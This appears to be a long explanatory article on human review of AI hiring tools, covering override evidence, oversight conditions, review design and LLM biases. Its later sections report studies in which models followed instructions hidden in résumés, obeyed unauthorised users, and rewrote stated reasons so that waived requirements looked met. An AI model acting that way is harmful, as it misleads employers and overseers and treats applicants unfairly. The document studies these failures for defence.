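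The job-test managers' exceptions seem to have made their hiring worse, which is surprising because the test should have been easy to improve on in any single case. Among workers who had left, green hires had stayed 11% longer on average than yellow hires, though the gap may be larger among all applicants, since managers presumably hired the most promising yellows. If people leave at a constant rate, an 11% advantage means that a green hire stays longer than a yellow one only about 53% of the time. A manager who learned anything useful from an interview should have been able to do better than that.

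An employer can limit exceptions without banning them, for example by capping their number or restricting only the managers whose exceptions turn out badly. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limits on discretion as well as softer measures, such as more feedback or pay tied to how hires perform. If managers are free to ignore the tool, a ban on exceptions could lead them not to use it at all. In the first maths experiment, two-thirds of the people who couldn't change the forecasts refused to use the model.

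The most familiar argument for discretion is that managers sometimes know a decisive fact that the software's data leaves out. If an applicant got a red grade because their internet connection failed halfway through the questionnaire, for example, the manager should override it. But such facts are rare, and managers at these firms made exceptions routinely. People may also overestimate how well they spot special cases. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated human forecasters as better than the model at finding underappreciated candidates, although the model's forecasts were more accurate. An employer could allow any exception based on a fact that a second person can check, and limit the number based on an impression.

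Disability raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on average accuracy. A timed online test may understate what an applicant with a visual impairment can do, and in many countries the employer has a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments. No quota on exceptions should limit these adjustments. But a manager's discretion is a poor way to meet the duty, because the manager may not know about the impairment, and a manager who does know could use that discretion to reject the applicant. It is safer to offer a different form of assessment before anyone sees a score, and to leave these cases out of the manager's exception rate.

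Managers' discretion may be worth more in skilled jobs. Hoffman and colleagues studied people who did one simple task on their own, and warn that a manager's private information could be more valuable where the work is complex. They cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals picked up useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures missed.

Jobs also change. If a call centre moves from selling by phone to handling complaints by chat, a test built on the old work may favour the wrong people. Managers may notice this first, but overriding scores one applicant at a time corrects the problem slowly and unevenly. The employer should stop using the scores for that job until someone has checked them against the new work. A sudden rise in overrides across many managers would be an early sign of the problem, which an employer that had banned overrides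 would miss.

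## What does a reviewer need for review to improve the outcome?

Banning overrides prevents bad exceptions, but it also prevents good reviewers from improving decisions. The strongest field evidence that reviewers can make such improvements comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters can use an AI-ranked list of candidates, search by hand, or do both. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that its recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters who used the list and then searched by hand contacted a more gender-balanced set of people than recruiters who only searched by hand. Both groups did better on this measure than the AI's list alone.

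The measure compares how often women and men are chosen:

ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected.

At 1.0, a woman with a CV in the database is as likely to be selected as a man. At 0.8, recruiters contact 80 women for every 100 men if the database holds equal numbers of each.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone, searching by hand | 0.813 |
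| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| Their choices from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Their choices from the later search | 0.876 |

The AI never contacted anyone on its own, so for that row Kaya and Bogers took as many people from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for the job.

The recruiters corrected part of the list's imbalance even though Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helped. When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 among the CVs they saw to 0.783 among those they opened and 0.854 among the people they contacted. But recruiters made a choice at each step, so the rise doesn't show that closer attention caused it.

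It is less clear why the later search was the most balanced part. Seeing the list may have changed what recruiters looked for, or the list may already have included many of the men they would otherwise have found, leaving a larger share of women among the remaining candidates.

The gap between using the list and ignoring it is small, at 0.041. The figure in the paper's text is 0.063, but that is the gap between the later search and recruiters working alone, so the significance test in the text may be for that comparison.

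The recruiters also decided for each job whether to use the list, based partly on how hard the job looked and its industry. They used it for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. The AI's own top candidates were slightly more balanced on the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.710) than across all jobs (0.699), which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. That difference of about 0.03 could account for much of the 0.041, and it has nothing to do with what the recruiters did.

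Errors in recording gender matter less, because the pattern was the same when Kaya and Bogers used only candidates' own answers. They had those answers for 41% of CVs, inferred gender from first names for about 36%, and left the rest as unknown.

A balanced list can also still contain poor matches, because the ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, including people who couldn't do the job. But jobs with more balanced lists got very slightly more positive replies from candidates (a correlation of 0.07), so balance doesn't seem to have done Jobindex any measurable harm.

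### Four conditions for effective oversight

Kaya and Bogers consider Jobindex's way of working in line with the conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). According to that paper, a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they have the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

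Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy, psychology and law to argue for these conditions, but did not test them experimentally. They also define access as having *sufficient* knowledge, so a recruiter who is a worse judge than the AI fails the condition by definition. The conditions therefore can't predict whether a particular recruiter will improve decisions, but are more useful for finding out why a review isn't working.

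Power means that the reviewer's decision makes a real difference. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An employer can test for power by looking at the last 20 rejections that recruiters overturned and checking how many of those applicants got an interview. If the system had already sent the rejection emails, or other people had filled the interview slots, the recruiters had no power. A recruiter who receives only the shortlist also has no power over the 900 people left off it.

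Reviewers can also have the formal power to change a decision but not dare to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in.

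Reviewers may have a screen full of information that lacks the one fact they need, so it's easy to overestimate what they can catch. A good test is to give them an application that the software misjudged for a known reason, and see whether they can find that reason from what they normally see. One director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-drafted scoring rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, and nobody had asked candidates about it, but the team scored them on it anyway and ranked them wrongly. Someone who checked only the scores would have had no reason to suspect the rubric.

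Self-control includes the ability to pay attention as well as the freedom to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. An employer can look for signs of fatigue by comparing the first and last hours of a long session. If recruiters often override the software at the start but rarely at the end, and the applications are similar throughout, they are probably tired. In the interview study by Avery and colleagues, recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, which suggests that fatigue can affect hiring. Airports deal with the same problem by randomly inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images and immediately telling screeners whether they spotted them.

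Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to observe, so it is easier to look at what the employer rewards. If a recruiter's only target is the number of vacancies filled per month, every override that delays a hire counts against them. Agency recruiters described colleagues who used AI to make a candidate's résumé more presentable to meet their targets, even though these colleagues had the power and knowledge to do better. The candidate then disappointed at interview.

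Even a conscientious reviewer can have conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for an unfair shortlist is to add people who look less suitable, the manager can't do both properly. An employer could make someone who doesn't have to fill the vacancy responsible for preventing unfairness.

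Paperwork can have a similar effect. If recruiters must write a report when they override the software but not when they agree with it, agreeing takes less work. Asking for a short reason in both cases, or in a random sample of both, removes that incentive.

The conditions may also depend on each other. In a drone task in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash that followed. Similarly, a recruiter who learns that overrides have no effect may stop looking for reasons to make them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends designing the overseer's work to be motivating and satisfying, because this could make good intentions more likely.

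### What employers wrongly assume

The European Union paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, and several take the four conditions for granted. For example, employers may assume that reviewers have the authority to decide or that they know what to do.

The Supervisor also argues that a decision can still be automated when a person supervises it, since someone who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it adds nothing to the decision. Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, an employer should therefore set safeguards as if the software were deciding alone. In the running example, that would mean testing the software on the 900 rejections as if no recruiter would look at them.

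Reviewers who usually agree with a system may still be thinking for themselves. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers who checked every case carefully and found the system usually right would have produced the same figure.

The Supervisor also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a defective system. Employers may test a product less thoroughly if they expect a recruiter to catch its mistakes, which may be too subtle to notice. The paper's examples, mostly from aviation, medicine, policing and welfare, are cases in which oversight failed, so they don't show how often it fails. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that overseers may rely on the AI too much and lack time or knowledge, but still think that from a regulator's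 point of view the extra safeguard seems better than none.

These positions are compatible if the employer tests the software alone first, and then tests whether review improves on it.

### Why recruiters feel in control

Employers can't tell whether the conditions hold by asking reviewers if they feel in charge. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters, who overwhelmingly said they controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" They tended to describe the AI's work as low-level help, such as filtering, taking notes or tidying up information.

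Yet many of them had let the AI prepare nearly everything they based their decisions on, from scoring rubrics to interview summaries. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect". A recruiter who used an internal AI tool to screen candidates compared it to a filter that kept her from wasting time, and said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom it removed.

The recruiters mistakenly counted only the last step as a decision. They may still have been right to feel in control, because they could have rewritten a rubric or opened a transcript, and a manager who signs a letter drafted by an assistant is still responsible for it.

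Many of them also had little say over whether to use AI at all. Senior management had told some to use it more, and one reported that AI use would be a company goal for the following year. Others turned to it because they were receiving so many AI-written applications. Several had become suspicious of résumés that matched the job too well, and one treated bold type as a sign that AI had written the document. When they stopped trusting the applications, some relied instead on "gut instinct" or their sense of whether a person would suit the company's culture.

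Falling back on cultural fit is a problem for human review because it is a well-known way for bias to enter hiring, even though recruiters may see judging it as the contribution AI can't make. One recruiter said her own bias was "so imbued" in her company's hiring that she had mixed feelings about relying on her impression of a candidate.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Surati and colleagues approached 560 people on LinkedIn, which yielded 19 participants, and included only people who used generative AI for hiring. They relied on what recruiters remembered and chose to say, and did not measure how much the AI changed anyone's decision. But the contradictions often appeared within a single interview, so they probably didn't come only from differences between companies.

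### Judging first and being made to think

An employer can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which makes them read the application first. The employer can also use the record later to check whether the reviewer knew something the AI didn't.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test of this idea, used a nutrition task rather than a hiring one. The 199 participants in the analysis, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer each time and identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient correctly in 75% of cases.

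Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, known as *cognitive forcing functions*. Depending on the design, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, had to click a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
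|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but participants who used them were still much worse at spotting the right ingredient on those questions than people who had never seen the AI's answer. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short wait.

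Forcing people to think also didn't improve their results overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time under the forcing designs. This difference is a rough estimate and might be due to chance. If it is real, the designs replaced some overreliance with underreliance and would raise accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. An employer with an 85% accurate tool would then lose a little accuracy by using them on every application.

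The forcing designs also had drawbacks for users, though smaller ones than people often report. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong, so an employer shouldn't choose a review screen by asking recruiters which one they prefer.

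The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. Participants were paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes of choosing ingredients, so recruiters may respond differently.

The Jobindex results complicate the case for judging first, because recruiters there searched after the AI had produced its list. But those recruiters could look for people the AI had left out, whereas a recruiter who checks a score can only agree or disagree with it. Judging first makes most sense when the recruiter and the AI assess the same person. When the task is to find candidates, a separate search may protect the recruiter's independence just as well.

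Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters should also explain a gut feeling in writing before they see any AI output. They didn't test this, but a colleague can check a written reason if it is concrete, such as "has run a team of this size" rather than "good energy".

### How many minutes per applicant?

Judging first takes time, because the recruiter has to read the application properly. For 1,000 applicants and a shortlist of 100, the hours are:

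| What one reviewer reads | Two minutes each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applications | 33 hours | 167 hours |
| The 900 rejections | 30 hours | 150 hours |
| The shortlist of 100 | 3 hours | 17 hours |
| The shortlist and 100 of the rejections | 7 hours | 33 hours |

Reading 1,000 applications for ten minutes each would take one reviewer more than four working weeks, which few employers will pay for. With 33 hours of reviewing time, an employer can either skim all 1,000 for two minutes each or read about 200 carefully.

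The better choice depends on what a recruiter can find out in two minutes. Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time, and a recruiter who spends two minutes on each application catches 20% of its errors but wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions. Over 1,000 applications, the recruiter fixes 30 errors and creates about 43. Now suppose the recruiter instead spends ten minutes on each of the 200 career changers and people with foreign qualifications from the earlier example, for whom the tool's error rate is 35%. If the recruiter catches 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 10% of the correct decisions, they fix 42 errors and create 13. These rates are invented, but they show how reading every application quickly can do more harm than leaving most of them unreviewed.

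There is little direct evidence on how much time a reviewer needs. Kaya and Bogers report that Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods. They think this may explain why the gender ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test it. On average, a Jobindex recruiter sees 106 CVs for a job and opens 24 of them. Spending ten minutes on each opened CV would take four hours per job.

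Reviewers who are given more time may not use it, as Dell'Acqua's freelance recruiters showed. An employer should measure the time reviewers actually spend, and should question any plan that needs ten minutes per case from someone whose target of 30 cases an hour allows only two.

### Masked names, second reviewers and training

Hiding names keeps a reviewer from reacting to them, but it can't remove bias already in the AI's ranking. Other details, such as membership of a heritage organisation, may also reveal the same information.

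Jobindex hid names, photos and gender throughout the study period, so the study doesn't show what effect hiding them had. When recruiters searched by hand, they were still less likely to contact women than men. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned some of its bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos.

Masking also makes it harder for reviewers to notice bias, because a recruiter who can't tell which candidates are women can't see whether the AI keeps ranking them low. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so the researchers had to infer it. An employer that hides such details from recruiters should have someone else hold them separately and compare outcomes between groups.

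A second reviewer might catch what the first one misses. The European Union paper calls this the "four-eyes principle" and describes two versions. One reviewer can check the other's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. The second version takes more work but avoids the risk that the second person just agrees with the first.

Whether it helps depends on who has to agree. Take the reviewer from the earlier table, who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct decisions. Suppose two such reviewers check 1,000 decisions by a tool that is 85% accurate, and make their mistakes independently:

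| Who can override the AI | Errors fixed | Errors created | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 90 | 85 | 85.5% |
| Either of two reviewers | 126 | 162 | 81.5% |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 54 | 9 | 89.6% |

Adding a second reviewer makes decisions better if both must agree to overrule the AI, but worse if either can do so alone. In practice, the gain would be smaller because both reviewers read the same CV and probably misjudge some of the same people. Requiring agreement also corrects fewer mistaken rejections. An employer most concerned about mistaken rejections might let either reviewer send a rejected applicant to interview but require both to agree before removing someone from the shortlist. Two reviewers need twice the hours, so it would make sense to use them only for close or important cases.

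The usual advice is to train people on the system's mistakes as well as on how to operate it. The Supervisor cites a process-control study in which people who had experienced failures during training were less prone to automation bias. Process control is a different kind of work, though, and experiencing errors is different from being told about them. Neither the warnings in the fake-review experiment nor the implicit association test that Wilson and colleagues tried had a clear effect.

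A training session for recruiters could therefore use real past applications, including some that the software misjudged, and ask recruiters to decide before they learn the answer. It should also include correct recommendations, or recruiters may learn to distrust the software in general and overrule it when it is right.

Recruiters also need to keep practising the work that AI now does for them. Some recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed no longer wanted to read résumés by hand. One with about a year's experience worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Another used it to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". She would have struggled to tell whether the AI had chosen the right questions. Assessing a few applications each week without AI would keep up that skill, and five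 would take less than an hour at ten minutes each.

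## What should the AI show, and what should it leave to the person?

Even a recruiter with good judgement will struggle to catch a mistake if the screen shows only the AI's conclusion. The AI could also show a score, an explanation, passages from the application or questions to ask at interview. The experiments support showing whatever helps people find errors quickly. In hiring, that probably means quoting the evidence for each job requirement and marking where evidence is missing. However, most of the research on how people rely on AI comes from fields other than hiring, and the recent tests with LLMs examined the models' output rather than the people who read it.

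| What the AI shows | What the reviewer can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, such as "shortlist" | Nothing, without redoing the work | Hides how close the decision was |
| A score with a stated confidence | Whether past scores matched results, if anyone kept them | Looks more exact than it is |
| An explanation | Whether the argument makes sense | A good argument can support a wrong answer |
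| A quotation for each requirement | Whether the passage exists and proves the point | Leaves out whatever the AI overlooked |
| Questions to ask | The applicant's answers | Steers the interview towards the AI's doubts |

### Verdicts and scores

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how much a verdict leaves out. They built 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs by taking suitable résumés and removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four openly available models judged them in six formats. Scores out of 100 reflected the changes best, and pass-or-fail verdicts reflected them worst.

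One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a résumé for a backend software job an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, including SQL and automated testing, and rose to 81.2 when the original gained three preferred ones. The model shortlisted every version every time, so a recruiter who saw only the shortlisting decision could not have told from it that required qualifications were missing.

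The same score can mean different things from different models, and a score of 72 doesn't mean a 72% chance of doing the job well. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's scores to its own verdicts. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 60 would suggest shortlisting with MiniMax-M3 and rejection with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that changes models but keeps its cut-off may change who gets an interview.

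When asked to compare two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

Verdicts also depend heavily on which model is used. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLM judges did not agree on a final judgement for 39% of résumés. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models played HR managers and assessed completed questionnaires, and none rated any candidate "Not Recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended everyone. Such recommendations don't help a recruiter choose between candidates, but a recruiter who sees only one report can't tell that every other candidate was strongly recommended too.

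### Does an explanation help?

On average, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at why. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

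On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer reached 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, though, one type of explanation improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious enough to make people wary.

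People also liked explanations that didn't significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by a person called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

The confidence figures did help show where the AI's mistakes were. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence. A person short of time could have checked only those 25. But the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without the confidence figures, so it can't show how much the figures helped. The model's raw confidence was also unreliable, so the researchers had to correct it using other reviews with known answers. Employers rarely have such answers for the applicants they rejected.

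Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations don't reduce overreliance when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on hard ones, because checking the explanation was easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were simpler to check reduced overreliance further, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

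The same reasoning applies to a recruiter. Suppose the tool is wrong about 15% of applicants, and the recruiter would willingly spend ten minutes to correct one error. Checking an application is then worth at most 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 minutes of their time. If reading the résumé takes three minutes, the recruiter will accept the tool's answer, but if checking a few quoted passages takes one minute, they will check. (The figures are invented, and assume that a check always finds the error.)

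Only one experiment here tested explanations in hiring. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations did not offset the harm of wrong advice in a personnel-selection task. Employers may still owe applicants an explanation by law, but that serves a different purpose from helping a reviewer catch errors.

### Evidence for each requirement

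Zhao and Wei propose marking each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown and pointing to the relevant passage. This fits these findings better than a paragraph of argument does. The passage matters more than the mark, because the mark can be wrong. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to label qualifications one by one, all of them reliably detected the added ones. They detected missing requirements far less consistently, from 87% of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro down to 26% for MiniMax-M3, so a checklist from MiniMax-M3 would have hidden most of the gaps.

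If the model had to quote the résumé for every requirement it marked as met, it would have nothing suitable to quote when a qualification was missing. Ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear in the résumé, and the recruiter can then judge whether they show that the candidate meets the requirement.

Quotations from a résumé are less useful for checking why an applicant was rejected. A recruiter can confirm in seconds that a quoted line about SQL exists, but has to read the whole résumé to confirm that SQL is never mentioned. When the AI finds no mention of a skill, it should therefore show the closest passage it found. For example, "No SQL found; closest match: 'built reporting databases'" lets the recruiter see that the applicant may have used SQL without naming it.

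The AI could also turn that gap into a question, such as which tools the applicant used to build the databases. The answer would give the recruiter information that the AI lacks. None of these experiments tested whether questions reduce overreliance. A list of only the AI's doubts could make an interviewer more suspicious of one applicant than another, so all applicants should get the same core questions.

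Roy and colleagues leave open whether more detailed records help reviewers find errors. An employer could test this by planting known mistakes in more and less detailed records and counting how many its recruiters catch in each.

### When the advice follows the person asking

A model may agree with a view the user has already voiced, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. A manager who writes "I don't think she's senior enough, do you?" may take the reply as a second opinion when it mostly repeats the manager's own view.

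Roy and colleagues tested a more direct version, in which a user with no authority to change the hiring rule told the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the applicant. The models complied 65% of the time when they had only the hiring rule. Instructions on who could change the rule cut this to 6%, and marking the user's words as a request cut it further, to about 1%. This measures obedience to an order rather than agreement with an opinion, but in both cases the model follows the user's wishes instead of the evidence.

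The models' stated reasons changed along with their decisions. In 2,191 cases, a later request, made by a user or hidden in a résumé's text, contradicted the original decision. The decision flipped in 93 cases, and in all 93 the reasons had new faults, such as recording an unmet requirement as met. New faults appeared in eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. A reviewer who read the reasons afterwards would therefore see a qualified applicant rather than a requested exception. The record should keep exceptions separate from qualifications, so that a waived requirement still appears as unmet.

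A manager can reduce sycophancy by asking a neutral question without giving their own view. If reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's, the system shouldn't pass that judgement to the AI.

Applicants can also try to influence the model by hiding instructions in a résumé where a person wouldn't notice them. With no protection, three of the four models often followed these instructions. Telling the model to treat the résumé as evidence rather than instructions stopped this completely in one model, but another still followed the hidden instructions even with a stronger safeguard. Employers therefore need to test the exact system they use, and reviewers should be suspicious of high praise that the model doesn't support with a quotation.

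Names can also affect a score. Roy and colleagues added 80 different names to each résumé and found no significant overall difference between surnames linked to India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The researchers picked out such pairs afterwards, and some differences went the other way, so they are not evidence of consistent bias, but they could still harm individual applicants. Other audits that Roy and colleagues cite did find gaps by race and gender.

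### Models that favour their own writing

How an application is written can matter as much as its content. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people before LLMs were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the one it judged stronger.

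The researchers measured bias as the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the person's. For GPT-4o the gap was 98 percentage points, meaning it chose its own summary about 99 times in 100. Its summaries may have been better written, so the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. After this adjustment, the gap was 67 to 82 points for six of the models, equivalent to choosing their own text in about 84% to 91% of evenly matched pairs. For the other three, all small models, it ranged from about zero to 28 points.

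Xu and colleagues gave a range of 68% to 92% in an earlier published abstract and 67% to 82% in the latest version of the paper.

Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even when people thought the human-written one was better. The bias was often smaller when the model only polished the applicant's summary, which is what many job seekers ask for. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 49 points, but the gap for Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B fell only from 79 to 69.

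When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the adjusted results showed that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's, and LLaMA showed little preference. "Self-preference" may therefore not be quite the right name, because much of the bias against human writing could be a preference for the style that LLMs share. If so, applicants who write their own résumés would lose out even when the employer uses a different model from other applicants.

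The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five people's résumés appeared in two versions, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the model, and the model picked four of the ten. An unbiased model would pick two of each version on average. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

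Those percentages seem to be gaps rather than ratios, because the paper's chart subtracts the percentage for human-written versions from the percentage for AI-written ones. If a 60-point gap means that AI-written versions took 80% of the places and human-written versions took 20%, the AI-written ones were four times as likely to get through.

The effect is probably smaller in real hiring, where applicants also differ in experience. The simulated applicants came in matched pairs with identical careers, so style could decide the result. The summary is also the part of a résumé where style matters most.

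Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text reduced LLaMA's gap from 79 to 30 points but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Combining each model's vote with those of two small models that had little bias cut GPT-4o's gap to 30, but much of that drop may not reflect better judgment. If the small models chose at random, they would outvote GPT-4o in a quarter of the cases where it picked its own text, which would halve the gap to 41. Random votes would also make it harder to identify the stronger applicant. An employer could instead leave summaries out and score only the work history and qualifications, although the study didn't test this.

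### Do models choose the people recruiters would choose?

A model's choice can look authoritative because it is consistent. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) compared 277 recruiters in Ecuador with GPT-4o-mini. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies, choosing between two similarly qualified applicants for each. In many pairs, the applicants differed in gender, Venezuelan origin or sexual orientation.

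The researchers created several versions of an AI recruiter, with 277 recruiters in each. "Robots" got only the task. "Avatars" also took on a real recruiter's background, and "Clones" saw only the parts of the application that that recruiter had opened. "Randomistas" decided by coin toss.

The researchers then scored everyone on how closely their choices matched a benchmark based on the AI's typical choices. If *m* is a recruiter's score, the chance of agreeing with the benchmark on a given pair is

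*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*m* − *b*))),

where *b* is the score at which agreement reaches 50% and *a* is how sharply agreement rises with the score. This is the method that exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions.

The average Robot scored 1.77 standard deviations above the average human. Giving the AI a recruiter's background reduced this gap only to 1.53, but also limiting it to what the recruiter had seen reduced the gap to 0.80. The gap therefore depended more on what the AI read than on the background it took on. The coin-tossers scored closest to the humans, 0.30 standard deviations below them.

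Even for jobs that required a degree, about three-quarters of the recruiters were more likely than not to agree with the benchmark, so they weren't ignoring the applications. Their judgments tended in the same direction as the AI's but were much less consistent.

It also doesn't show that the AI chose better. The researchers deliberately made the applicants similar, so most pairs had no right answer. Abril and colleagues argue that choosing at random is fair in that situation. When the evidence doesn't favor either applicant, the AI should therefore report a tie instead of naming a winner.

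### What developers require

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm people's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified person to review employment advice, but only when the output goes to consumers rather than businesses. Developers often revise these terms, so an employer should check the version in force.

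An employer could meet the wording of a rule on human review by having a recruiter approve 900 rejections with one click.

Developers also publish guidelines on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models not to be sycophantic and to treat instructions inside documents as information rather than orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the same guidance and also asks for confidence that matches the evidence. These documents describe intended behavior, so employers still have to test how a model handles their own applications and prompts.

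### A manager asks whom to dismiss

Suppose a manager has to cut one post from a customer-service team. She tells an AI assistant that she is leaning towards Daniel's, because he closes the fewest cases, and asks who should go. If the assistant replied only "Daniel", she would have nothing to check and couldn't tell whether it had weighed the evidence or just agreed with her.

A more useful reply would have four parts:

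| Part of the reply | What it tells the manager |
|---|---|
| Criteria | She hasn't given any selection criteria. The assistant asks which ones the employer has set, so that it can apply them to the whole team. |
| Evidence | Daniel closed 240 cases last month, against a team average of 300. The calendar shows that he spent eight of his 20 working days training new colleagues. |
| Gaps | The figures cover one month and don't measure quality. Two team members have no recent appraisal, and the records don't give the reasons for absences. |
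| Whose decision it is | The manager and HR have to decide, after hearing from the people affected. The assistant hasn't recommended anyone. |

Because of the training, Daniel worked on cases for only 12 days. He closed 240, or 20 a day, while a colleague with the average total who worked on cases for all 20 days closed 15 a day. By cases closed per day, Daniel may be one of the fastest people on the team.

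The longer reply can still mislead the manager. Daniel may have taken the easiest cases, and giving his daily rate without mentioning that possibility would favor him, just as giving only a name counted against him. She should be able to open the case records and the calendar from the reply and check both figures.

If the employer supplies its criteria, the assistant can apply them to everyone and show each person's result, including where a small change in how the criteria are weighted would change the order. The assistant shouldn't invent the weights, because whether speed matters more than quality or experience is a choice about what the employer values, and the manager will have to defend that choice to the person who loses the job.

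## How can a system learn from hiring results it only partly sees?

Employers usually see results only for the people they chose, and a model that learns from those people alone can repeat an old mistake indefinitely. The main remedy is to interview some applicants because the model is unsure about them, so that it can learn from their results. When tested on one large company's records, a model that did this picked a more diverse group than the company's recruiters had, and probably a stronger one.

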